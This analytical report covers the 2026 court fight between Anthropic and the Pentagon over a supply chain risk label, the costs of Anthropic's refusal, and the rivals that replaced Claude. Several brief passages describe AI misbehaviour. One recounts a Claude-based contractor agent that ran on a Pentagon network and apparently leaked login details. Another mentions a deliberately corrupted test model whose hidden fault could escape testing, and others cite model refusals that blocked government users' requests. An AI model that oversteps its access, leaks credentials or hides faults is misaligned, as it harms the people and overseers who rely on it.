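Katsas wrote the majority opinion of September 25, and Rao joined it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a news site's account of the ruling, quotes its main passages. The majority held that FASCSA covers anyone who manipulates a product to deny its user some function, whether or not they mean harm. The definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

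In the majority's view, Anthropic trains Claude to decline certain tasks. The opinion describes how the company has blocked help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and how it trains Claude on a constitution to give it values and a character. Anthropic's strongest technical argument was that it cannot alter a model that is already running. The majority answered that the company still decides how the next model will behave, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

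The majority is right that the Pentagon cannot keep the same model for years while rivals improve theirs. Lin had answered the same worry by noting that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Those safeguards reduce the risk but don't remove it, because testing can miss a well-hidden fault, as Anthropic's experiment with a deliberately corrupted model showed.

A bigger problem with the majority's reading is that every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that counts as manipulating a product to deny a function, they all pose a supply chain risk under FASCSA. The definition would then cover almost every AI supplier, and a supplier's exclusion would depend on whether the secretary found it necessary.

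The majority also viewed the Pentagon's evidence more favorably than Lin did. It wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had "on more than one occasion" stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The best-documented case is the CDC's trouble with the commercial model, which refuses more requests than Claude Gov does. The majority said that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. But neither Michael nor Amodei had claimed that the contract barred that use.

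Judges usually defer to the executive on national security, and the majority did so again on whether Hegseth had to use milder measures. It accepted that he could make "a clean break" and avoid the delay and cost of examining each contractor's use of Claude. Lin, applying Section 3252, had faulted him because nothing showed that anyone had considered milder measures.

The majority said that any failure to give Anthropic advance notice was harmless. It reasoned that an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference, because the Pentagon had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on March 19 and the company had replied and lost. This reasoning puts suppliers at a disadvantage, because an official who has already announced a "final" decision is less likely to change his mind than one who has yet to decide, and his refusal is then treated as proof that an earlier reply would have been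 pointless. The majority also found the matter urgent enough for the Constitution to allow a hearing after the decision, while Lin had found no urgency.

### Speech or a contract term

The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy did not cause the exclusion. In its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic turned down a contract term that officials "deemed essential".

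The two courts considered partly different speech. The D.C. Circuit contrasted the refusal with Anthropic's support for regulating AI, which the company had voiced for years without losing its contracts. Lin focused on the company's public criticism of the Pentagon during the talks. The courts also judged different acts, since only Lin had to explain the government-wide ban and the boycott, which look much more like punishment than an ordinary choice of supplier does.

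The two courts still disagree, because Michael's complaint about hostile statements to the press was part of the case for both designations. Lin treated it as direct evidence of retaliation, while the majority thought the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's refusal. The majority's view seems at least as plausible as Lin's for the narrower decision to stop using Claude, since Hegseth was demanding the same clause from every AI supplier.

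But the majority's speech ruling does not fit well with its reading of FASCSA. The two limits Anthropic refused to drop are contract terms that it has no technical means of enforcing. The risk the majority identified comes from training, so the refusal is relevant to that risk only if it suggests that Anthropic might build the same limits, or others, into a later model. A customer could reasonably wonder about that, but Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had planned it.

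### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the majority had misread "manipulate". As Bot Mutiny quotes her, she pointed to the surrounding words, including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Lawyers often read the last, general item in a list in light of the specific ones before it, so a ban on "knives, guns and other dangerous items" probably doesn't cover a cup of hot coffee.

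In the majority's favor, Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, and it wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010. Both choices suggest that it wanted the newer law to reach further. But a law can cover more people without covering more kinds of conduct, and an American employee who secretly corrupts a product is "any person" too. Kevin Frazier (2026) sided with Henderson's general approach in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, written for the national security law site Lawfare. He criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

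Henderson also worried that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not think Congress had written the law to punish "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She argued that Anthropic did not fall within the definition of a supply chain risk, though the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse summarizes her as arguing that it did.

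The majority ruled against Anthropic, holding that the Pentagon could exclude the company without proving that it was an adversary or a likely saboteur. The judges did not say that it was either, and they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition in Section 3252.

### What the rulings imply about sincerity

The majority wrote that it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but this was not a finding. The judges had decided that motives did not matter under FASCSA, so they could assume Anthropic's were good without weakening their argument, and a supplier that refused for publicity would also have lost.

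Lin's findings bear more directly on whether Anthropic was sincere. She found that the limits had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic high-level clearances and praised its work, so Anthropic probably did not invent them for a fight in early 2026. She also described the private talks as respectful throughout, which counts somewhat against Michael's claim that Anthropic was using them to stage a public quarrel. But she was examining the government's motives, and Anthropic's mattered only where they helped explain the government's. Winning a free speech claim also does not prove that a speaker is sincere, because the First Amendment protects even people who criticize the government to please their customers.

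Neither court decided whether the limits are wise, including how reliable Claude would have to be before it could run a weapon, or whether the Pentagon should be able to search purchased data about Americans. Someone could agree with Lin about the law and disagree with Anthropic about the limits, or the reverse.

The September ruling may make future refusals stronger evidence that a company is committed to its limits. If other suppliers now believe that refusing a contract term could get them excluded from defense work, a company that doesn't care about its limits has more reason to accept the term. Anthropic refused in February, before there was any such ruling to consider.

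### The pending appeals

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued in the petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit precedent and with Lin's judgment.

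A week later, former CIA director and defense secretary Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take it. Morse cited three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. These cases show that the court is willing to reverse such rulings, but estimating how likely it is to do so would also require counting the ones it left alone.

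The petition was still undecided when Morse wrote. In August, the government's Ninth Circuit appeal of Lin's March injunction was on hold at both sides' request, pending the D.C. Circuit's ruling. For now, Lin's judgment protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the boycott, while the FASCSA designation keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work for the Pentagon.

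## What the refusal cost Anthropic and what it gained

Amodei risked much more than the $200 million agreement when he refused the Pentagon's terms on February 26, 2026. Hegseth had threatened to cut Anthropic off from military contractors, including companies it depends on for chips and computing. A court later blocked most of that punishment, and Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year. But Amodei's motives should be judged more by what he could foresee in February than by how things turned out.

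### How small the contract was

The agreement ran for two years, so its ceiling was about $100 million a year. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025, when it won the agreement, and $17 billion in the same quarter of 2026. Those are yearly rates of $5.6 billion and $68 billion. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* gives a yearly rate for early March 2026, about a week after the refusal.

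| Period | Revenue at a yearly rate | $100 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 1.8% |
| Early March 2026 | Almost $20 billion | 0.5% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.15% |

These percentages are rough. The Pentagon might have spent much less than the ceiling, and the ceiling excludes any later contracts and what Anthropic earned from the military through Palantir and other contractors. The yearly rates also assume that revenue stays level for a year, and Anthropic's did not.

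Still, no reasonable correction would make the agreement a large part of Anthropic's business. If Amodei had risked nothing else, his refusal would be weak evidence of his principles, since many companies would give up half a percent of revenue for a week of favorable press.

### What Anthropic risked in February

Hegseth's ultimatum also covered every other federal agency and the Pentagon's partners, according to the undisputed account that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted. Amodei therefore knew before he refused that he might lose the entire federal market and the contractors who serve it. On February 25, Fortune (2026) wrote that the Pentagon might take action that "could cripple" Anthropic's business.

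Read literally, the ban Hegseth announced two days later also covered Anthropic's suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026) pointed out that Nvidia does business with the military and sells Anthropic the chips it needs to survive. Google, an Anthropic investor, and Amazon, whose cloud hosts Claude, also do business with the Pentagon.

Anthropic had raised more than $60 billion from over 200 investors, about half of it in the month of the refusal. The new money would have helped it survive losing a customer, but not losing its chips. It also gave the company more to lose. At Anthropic's valuation of $380 billion, even a 1 percent chance of ruin would have meant an expected loss of $3.8 billion for its owners, 19 times the ceiling of the Pentagon agreement.

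Anthropic had reason to doubt that a boycott would happen. Hegseth had no legal power to order one, as government lawyers later conceded, and Anthropic called the designation "legally unsound" as soon as he announced it. But an unlawful order can do a lot of damage before a judge stops it, because a company that depends on military contracts has little reason to defy the defense secretary for the sake of an AI supplier.

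Anthropic was also giving up a market that had just started to grow quickly. Its annualized revenue from public sector customers quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and it expected this business to reach "multiple billions" within five years, according to a court declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector, that Reuters summarized in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. In late March, unnamed insiders told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that a lasting blacklisting would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. This much higher estimate presumably includes a lot of work for contractors, and it may be somewhat optimistic about future sales.

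### What Anthropic told the court it feared

Semafor reported in March that Anthropic publicly insisted the designation would have little effect on its business. The company told military contractors that the designation "doesn't (and can't)" restrict their use of Claude on work unrelated to their Pentagon contracts. Then on March 9, its executives told a court that the government's actions could cost it billions.

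Anthropic had reasons to say both things. It wanted to keep nervous customers, and it also had to convince a judge that it faced irreparable harm. The statements are easier to reconcile than they look, because Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, estimated the losses under two readings of the government's orders. The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court* reproduces his declaration at length:

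- **Narrow reading:** Customers stop using Claude only in work for the Pentagon. Rao thought this put hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue at risk.
- **Broad reading:** Customers fear that any dealings with Anthropic could cost them government contracts. Rao thought that defense contractors and others who depend on the Pentagon would be the likeliest to take this view, and that it could cut revenue from them by 50 to 100 percent.

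Rao estimated that Anthropic could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of 2026 revenue, after allowing for how likely each kind of customer was to choose the broad reading. Anthropic assumed the narrow reading in its public reassurances. Ramasamy and Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, gave more specific figures.

| What was at stake | Amount | Position on March 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from existing and expected Pentagon contracts | Over $150 million | Anthropic expected to lose it immediately |
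| Yearly public sector revenue expected in 2026 | Over $500 million | Could shrink or disappear if contractors left |
| Future sales through a partner working for the Food and Drug Administration | Over $100 million | Lost when the partner chose a rival model |
| Negotiations with financial institutions | About $180 million | Disrupted |
| One customer's contract | $15 million | Paused |
| A financial technology company's contract | $10 million | Cut to $5 million |

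The yearly loss on Pentagon contracts is higher than the agreement's ceiling of about $100 million a year, so the ceiling understates what the military was worth to Anthropic.

The four commercial items total about $300 million, or 1.5 percent of Anthropic's yearly revenue at the time. Most of that was money Anthropic hoped to earn, and some of the deals could still have gone ahead. The only contract reduction for which Smith gave an exact figure was $5 million, and that customer blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon.

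Losses would have reached billions only if many more customers had reacted the same way. More than 100 businesses had contacted Anthropic to express what Smith called "deep fear, confusion and doubt". They were a tiny fraction of its more than 300,000 business customers, a figure given in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), although large customers probably had the most questions.

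Rao also worried about investors. Anthropic had earned a little over $5 billion in its entire commercial history and had spent more than $10 billion on training and running its models. It needed outside money to build the next ones. Rao feared that investors would avoid a company that was losing customers and that customers would avoid one that was struggling to raise money. One major investor told him that the Pentagon had contacted several of the investor's portfolio companies to ask about their use of Claude.

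The executives made these statements under oath, but they were asking for an injunction and had a strong incentive to include every loss they could find. Rao's estimate of billions also depended on guesses about how frightened customers would be.

### What Anthropic lost

By early March, at least a dozen federal agencies had begun cutting off Claude, including the Treasury, the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The State Department told staff in a message to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, ordered Anthropic to stop work.

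Losing the civilian agencies' business probably cost Anthropic little at first, since it had offered them Claude for $1 the previous summer. Losing the chance to charge them later was a bigger loss. Contractors who built products for these agencies were worth more to Anthropic, as the Food and Drug Administration project shows.

Military contractors reacted in different ways. Alexander Harstrick, whose firm J2 Ventures invests in defense startups, said most of its companies were "very strict in their interpretation" of the rules, Booth reported for CNBC. Microsoft's lawyers read the rules narrowly and decided that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defense, Fortune (2026) reported. Lockheed Martin, a large weapons maker, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any one AI model. That was bad news for Anthropic, since a customer with other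 models can drop Claude without much trouble.

Judge Lin's injunction on March 26 lifted the boycott and the government-wide ban after a month, so nobody can say whether Rao's forecast would have come true. The results since then do not look like the spiral he feared. The growth rates in Fortune's November report imply that Anthropic took in about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, before reaching $17 billion in the third. Revenue thus more than doubled in the second quarter, the first full quarter after the blacklisting. Investors also raised their valuation of the company. PitchBook (2026), which analyzes private companies, later examined a figure of $965 billion, about two and a half times the valuation at the time of the refusal.

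Anthropic is growing so fast that it might have earned another billion dollars without the dispute, and nobody outside the company would know. The losses it can document are mostly in government work. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon said in June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models. The D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out. A reasonable guess is that the refusal has cost Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars a year so far, along with whatever it would eventually have earned from the military.

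### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic had to describe the dispute again in its prospectus for a share sale. It cited Trump's order and the designation, and wrote that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions attributable to these events". Reuters saw the prospectus before its release, and Business Standard published the Reuters report as *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

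Anthropic used the word "may" seven months after the refusal. US securities law discourages companies from presenting a loss they have already suffered as only a possibility, so the wording is slight evidence that the damage by then had not been large compared with the company's revenue, though it is also standard legal caution.

Anthropic filed the prospectus publicly on October 26 and applied to list its shares on the Nasdaq. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. The company also said customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts. These warnings deserve somewhat less weight because Anthropic spent about 94 pages on risks, including a catastrophe for humanity. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic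 Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) also notes that companies, especially government contractors, routinely warn investors about changes in policy.

Anthropic also told investors about a second clash. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. Because Anthropic sells access to its best models, the restrictions could have cost it more than losing the Pentagon's business. They count as a cost of the refusal only if the administration imposed them because of the earlier dispute. Hegseth used the occasion to boast that he had kicked Anthropic out of the Pentagon "forever", but his boast doesn't show why the Commerce Department acted.

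### Sign-ups, recruits and new products

Anthropic gained most clearly among consumers. In the days after Hegseth's announcement, consumers showing their support drove "unprecedented demand" for Claude, according to Bloomberg Government, and Claude passed ChatGPT in app downloads that March. The surge followed the news so quickly that the dispute almost certainly caused much of it.

But it can't explain much of Anthropic's growth. Revenue rose by about $6.8 billion between the first and second quarters of 2026. At $20 a month per subscriber, or $60 a quarter, Anthropic would have needed more than 110 million new subscribers to earn that much from consumers. Some people who install an app in protest also never pay for it. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, said in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* that Claude had a solid base of business users but was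 "just not competitive" with consumers.

Anthropic was already growing quickly before the dispute. According to Bloomberg Government, it began the year with surging sales and several viral products, and it already led the market in AI tools for programmers with Claude Code. Its annualized revenue more than doubled between late 2025 and the first week of March, so the refusal had only a few days to affect it. In the following months, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model used in cybersecurity, and released Fable 5. New products and business customers explain most of the growth far better than admiration for Amodei does.

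Some businesses may have chosen Claude because the refusal impressed them, or because the news introduced them to it. To measure this, someone would have to ask new customers why they signed up, or compare sales in places where people followed the dispute closely with sales in places where they didn't.

The effect on hiring is even harder to measure. Axios reported that Pentagon officials suspected Amodei had written his public statement partly for engineers at rival companies and for his own employees, some of whom were upset about Claude's part in the Venezuelan raid. Some employees of rival companies, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, did sign the brief supporting Anthropic. SGNL Intelligence's *The Anthropic Paradox* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, reports that an OpenAI vice president of research joined Anthropic around this time, but it doesn't connect the move to the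 dispute, and researchers often change companies.

### Whether the refusal was a costly signal

The costly signal test compares what Amodei could expect to lose with what he could expect to gain. Anthropic was nearly certain to lose $150 million a year in Pentagon revenue. If Amodei also saw a one in ten chance of a lasting ban that would cost $3 billion in a year, that risk added $300 million, bringing the expected loss to $450 million.

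At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 1.9 million extra subscribers who stayed for a full year to make up for that, before paying for the computing they used. If the chance of a ban was one in five, it would have needed about 3.1 million. Only the $150 million figure comes from Anthropic, but the example suggests that a consumer surge alone would have been risky to count on, especially for a company that was not strong with consumers.

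Keeping employees may have been a better commercial reason to refuse. Few people know how to build these models, and some of those at Anthropic had joined because of its promises about safety. If signing had driven away researchers whose work accounted for 1 percent of the company's value, Anthropic would have lost $3.8 billion. That equals the owners' expected loss from the 1 percent chance of ruin, so a slightly different guess for either could change which was larger. Anthropic's executives could judge much better than outsiders how many researchers would leave.

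A company that cared only about its image had easier options than refusing. According to Michael, the Pentagon had offered to acknowledge existing laws and policies in writing. Anthropic could have signed, called that language a victory for safety, and kept its customer. OpenAI did something similar when it signed its own deal and later said it was working on more guardrails for surveillance. Anthropic's employees and admirers might have seen through such a deal, but most of the public would probably not have read the contract.

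Pentagon officials told Axios that if Amodei had just wanted to walk away, he should have made less noise. The criticism is partly fair, since he evidently wanted people to know his reasons. But the press was already covering Hegseth's deadline, and Anthropic could hardly have hidden the outcome.

A company concerned only with its image might have refused, but only if it cared a great deal about its own staff and thought Hegseth was mostly bluffing. Hegseth had given Anthropic reason to take him seriously by specifying the penalty and the time. The refusal is therefore fairly good evidence of principle, and much better evidence than the size of the contract would suggest. Anthropic's continued refusal is weaker evidence, partly because the company announced on February 27 that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position, so giving in after that would also have badly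 hurt its image.

The best evidence of Anthropic's motives would be documents from the three days between the ultimatum and the deadline. Revenue forecasts, legal advice about the boycott and estimates of how many employees would resign could show what Anthropic's leaders expected to lose by each choice. A plan to advertise the refusal, with a forecast of new subscribers, would support the cynical view that it was marketing. If Amodei read a warning from Rao that the company could lose billions and refused anyway, that would be hard to reconcile with that view.

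Without such documents, a refusal that nobody hears about is a better test of whether a company is seeking praise. The closest known case is from 2025, when Anthropic turned down federal law enforcement contractors, although it risked much less then than in February 2026.

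## Who replaced Claude and what Anthropic still does for the government

OpenAI reached a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on February 27, 2026, the same day Hegseth blacklisted Anthropic. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, and in October it said it had stopped using Claude. Anthropic's refusal deprived the military of one supplier, but the military still had access to advanced AI. How far Anthropic's limits still restrict military use of AI depends on the terms its rivals accepted.

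### OpenAI's contract and its stated limits

OpenAI published part of its contract a day after the deal. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The first two are close to Anthropic's limits.

The contract itself is looser and lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", which is in substance the clause Anthropic refused. The Pentagon agreed not to let the models "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Astral Codex Ten's blog post *All Lawful Use* concluded that the only rules specific to autonomous weapons are Pentagon policy, mainly Directive 3000.09. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard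 that lacks a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Pentagon lawyer could argue that an officer exercises enough judgment by launching the weapon, and that the directive does not require control over each attack.

OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change could not loosen it. The published wording only partly supports this. The sentence about testing gives the directive's date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to policy in general. The difference could matter because on June 5 Trump ordered the Pentagon to produce a new version of the directive within 90 days, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

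The company relies more on limiting where its models run. It supplies them only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer inside a drone, and says a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on such a device. This is a real obstacle, because a weapon that depends on a distant data center is useless once an enemy jams its radio link. But a cloud model could still pick targets for a fleet of drones before launch, and the drones could then attack without further instructions.

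The first version of the surveillance terms was weak because it banned "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with" existing legal authorities, which the Pentagon reads as allowing it to buy location data. After several days of criticism, OpenAI announced two more sentences on March 2. The first forbids the Pentagon to use the system "intentionally" to surveil US persons and nationals domestically. The second extends this to "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", including with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

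These additions cover most of what worried Amodei about purchased records. The deal doesn't cover the Defense Intelligence Agency, which bought Americans' location data for years. Special Operations Command, which bought access to Locate X, is not an intelligence agency, so the new wording matters more there. The wording is stricter than Anthropic's limit in one way, because it omits the word "mass", so deliberately tracking a single American through purchased data would seem to violate it. But it is also narrower, because a "U.S. person" in surveillance law is generally a citizen or permanent resident, which leaves out a foreign student in Texas.

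The weak points are the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". An analyst who searches ten million phones for a foreign spy could say that the surveillance of Americans was incidental. The first sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a lawyer might read as permitting anything lawful. The Intercept (2026) thought the company's muddled account of the changes only raised more questions about how willing it was to do what the government wanted. Astral Codex Ten found nothing in the contract to prevent the lawful kinds of surveillance that Amodei had described, but this criticism fits the February text better than the amended one.

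OpenAI can make a stronger case than Anthropic could that it is able to enforce its limits. It runs its own safety filters on the Pentagon's deployment and can update them, and its engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the government. Anthropic had nothing comparable on Claude Gov. OpenAI says these measures let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

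| | Anthropic's terms before the blacklisting | OpenAI's contract after March 2 |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Uses outside Anthropic's restrictions | "All lawful purposes", with exclusions |
| Autonomous weapons | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Banned where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance of Americans | Mass surveillance banned | Intentional domestic surveillance banned |
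| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Could be customers | Excluded without a new agreement |
| Supplier's view of use | None on Claude Gov | Own filters and cleared staff |

### "Safety theater"

Amodei made his charge of "safety theater" in a message to his staff within hours of the February 27 posts, before most of this was public. He could not have read the March 2 additions and may not have read any of the contract. The charge is fairly accurate about the weapons clause, which adds little to Pentagon policy. It is too harsh on the amended surveillance terms, and also on the filters if they work as OpenAI describes. Khlaaf used the same phrase about Anthropic's own position.

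OpenAI's statement appeared before the memo leaked, but it addresses the same charge. The company said its agreement had "more guardrails than any previous agreement for classified AI deployments, including Anthropic's". It added that other labs had "reduced or removed" their safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a largely fair description of Claude Gov. OpenAI also said it did not know why Anthropic had failed to get the same deal. It had asked the Pentagon to offer those terms to every lab and had told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk.

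It is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI. Michael objected most to a supplier that might interfere with an operation, yet OpenAI kept "full discretion" over filters that can presumably block a request, while Anthropic's contract could not block anything. OpenAI may have conceded the principle Hegseth cared about, that the law, not the supplier, sets the limits, and then negotiated over details. The Pentagon also needed a substitute quickly, with strikes on Iran beginning the next day. Personal and political dislike of Anthropic probably made the same words easier to accept from another company. If any of these explanations is right, the practical danger of a supplier's safeguards can't have been the main problem.

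### Google, xAI and a rule for everyone

The Pentagon also reached an early deal for classified work with xAI, the maker of the Grok models, according to Outlook Business' *US Military Was Using Anthropic Models as It Bombed Iran*. In May the Pentagon announced formal agreements with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the companies agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use".

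That phrase makes the law the general limit, as Hegseth's January memorandum required. It does not show whether Google's or xAI's contract also has exclusions like OpenAI's. Google had already accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work but withdrew from the drone swarm contest after an ethics review. A company can therefore accept the broad clause and still turn down particular projects. A supplier that wants to avoid a public fight can keep a limit more quietly this way, but only on projects that need its active help. Once a general-purpose model is on the network, the customer can put it to new uses without starting a new project.

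The White House then made it harder for any company to do what Anthropic had done. Trump's June 5 order, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, told officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The Council on Foreign Relations said this covers companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology, and that it was largely considered a response to the Anthropic dispute. Under the memorandum, suppliers also need the government's approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that troops depend on, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

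Anthropic never had that power over a model on a classified network, but OpenAI has something like it. If OpenAI updated a filter and the new version blocked requests the old one allowed, an official might call that degrading the system. OpenAI's strongest safeguard may therefore depend on the government's permission. The privacy group EPIC complained in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

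The D.C. Circuit's September ruling added to the pressure. Vincent reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (2026) that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials warned the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". A contractor that insists on a limit now risks a designation as well as the loss of its contracts.

### How long it took to remove Claude

The Pentagon's 180-day order gave it until about September 1 to remove Anthropic's products. On March 17, Cameron Stanley, its chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month to begin moving off the Anthropic products that US forces were using in the war with Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). In June, the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems,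 according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He said the Pentagon had moved all the work on Maven "months ago", Vincent reported.

The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, a story Prensa Libre republished in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but fell behind because Claude was built into so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a South Korean summary of the BBC's reporting. The BBC's sources contradicted Michael, saying that Claude had still been in Maven only days before. Both accounts could be partly true if most of Maven's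 users had switched by summer and a few functions had not. But Michael said "all", and he had an interest in making the change look easy.

Some use of Claude was outside the Pentagon's control. At the end of October, *Accenture contractor’s Claude agent ran on a Pentagon network* (Constantin, 2026) described a WIRED report that an AI agent built on Claude had run inside a Pentagon network for two months and appeared to have sent login details to a risky website. An agent is a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself. The incident reveals little about Anthropic's limits, but it shows that ordering a supplier's removal does not remove its product from every contractor's computer. If the Pentagon can miss a banned model on its own network, a supplier outside that network has even less chance of noticing a banned use.

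Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than both. He is hardly neutral, given his role in the dispute and his reported xAI stock. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer replaced four hours of work on government systems. That comparison is also unfair to the replacements, because the official blamed the government platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the model to their email.

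Michael was more persuasive when he said the Pentagon had been wrong to depend on a single model, whoever made it, because the leading company changes so often. Having several suppliers protects the military against a product that falls behind and against a refusal. It also means no company is likely to have as much leverage as Anthropic had in February.

### Mythos and Anthropic's remaining government work

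Anthropic kept working with the government. From April 2026, it briefed officials on Mythos, its model used in cybersecurity, and gave some agencies access. The NSA and NASA reportedly used it. The company also held talks with the White House, which Judge Lin later cited as evidence.

NASA could use Anthropic's products because it is a civilian agency and Lin's injunction of March 26 had blocked Trump's order to stop using them. The NSA, however, is part of the Pentagon, which was telling its other offices to remove Claude. If the reports are right, at least some officials thought Mythos was useful enough to justify using a supplier that Hegseth had called a danger to national security. Michael would presumably argue that an agency can study a powerful hacking tool without relying on it in battle.

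The administration was also divided at a higher level. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklisting despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026).

This work does not by itself break either of Anthropic's limits, because finding flaws in software is neither autonomous warfare nor mass surveillance. The company's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations in January. The NSA is still an uncomfortable customer for a company that opposes mass surveillance, since it is the agency OpenAI's contract excludes by name. A model that finds ways into software could help defend American networks or help an agency break into phones abroad. Anthropic accepts foreign intelligence work, so its rules might also allow the second use.

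Outsiders cannot tell from the public usage policy which rules apply, because the policy allows Anthropic to write separate terms for government customers. The company has kept defending both limits in court, and no known contract shows that it has dropped either. The most direct test of whether it has kept to those limits would be whether it gave the NSA the same terms it had demanded from the Pentagon, but that is not publicly known. It would also be a hard test, because the government wanted Mythos and Anthropic wanted the administration to end the dispute, so both had reasons to leave awkward clauses vague.

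### What Congress did

Congress largely stayed out of the dispute in February. By summer, several members had introduced bills on military AI, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had written rules into its version of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027, the annual law that sets defense policy.

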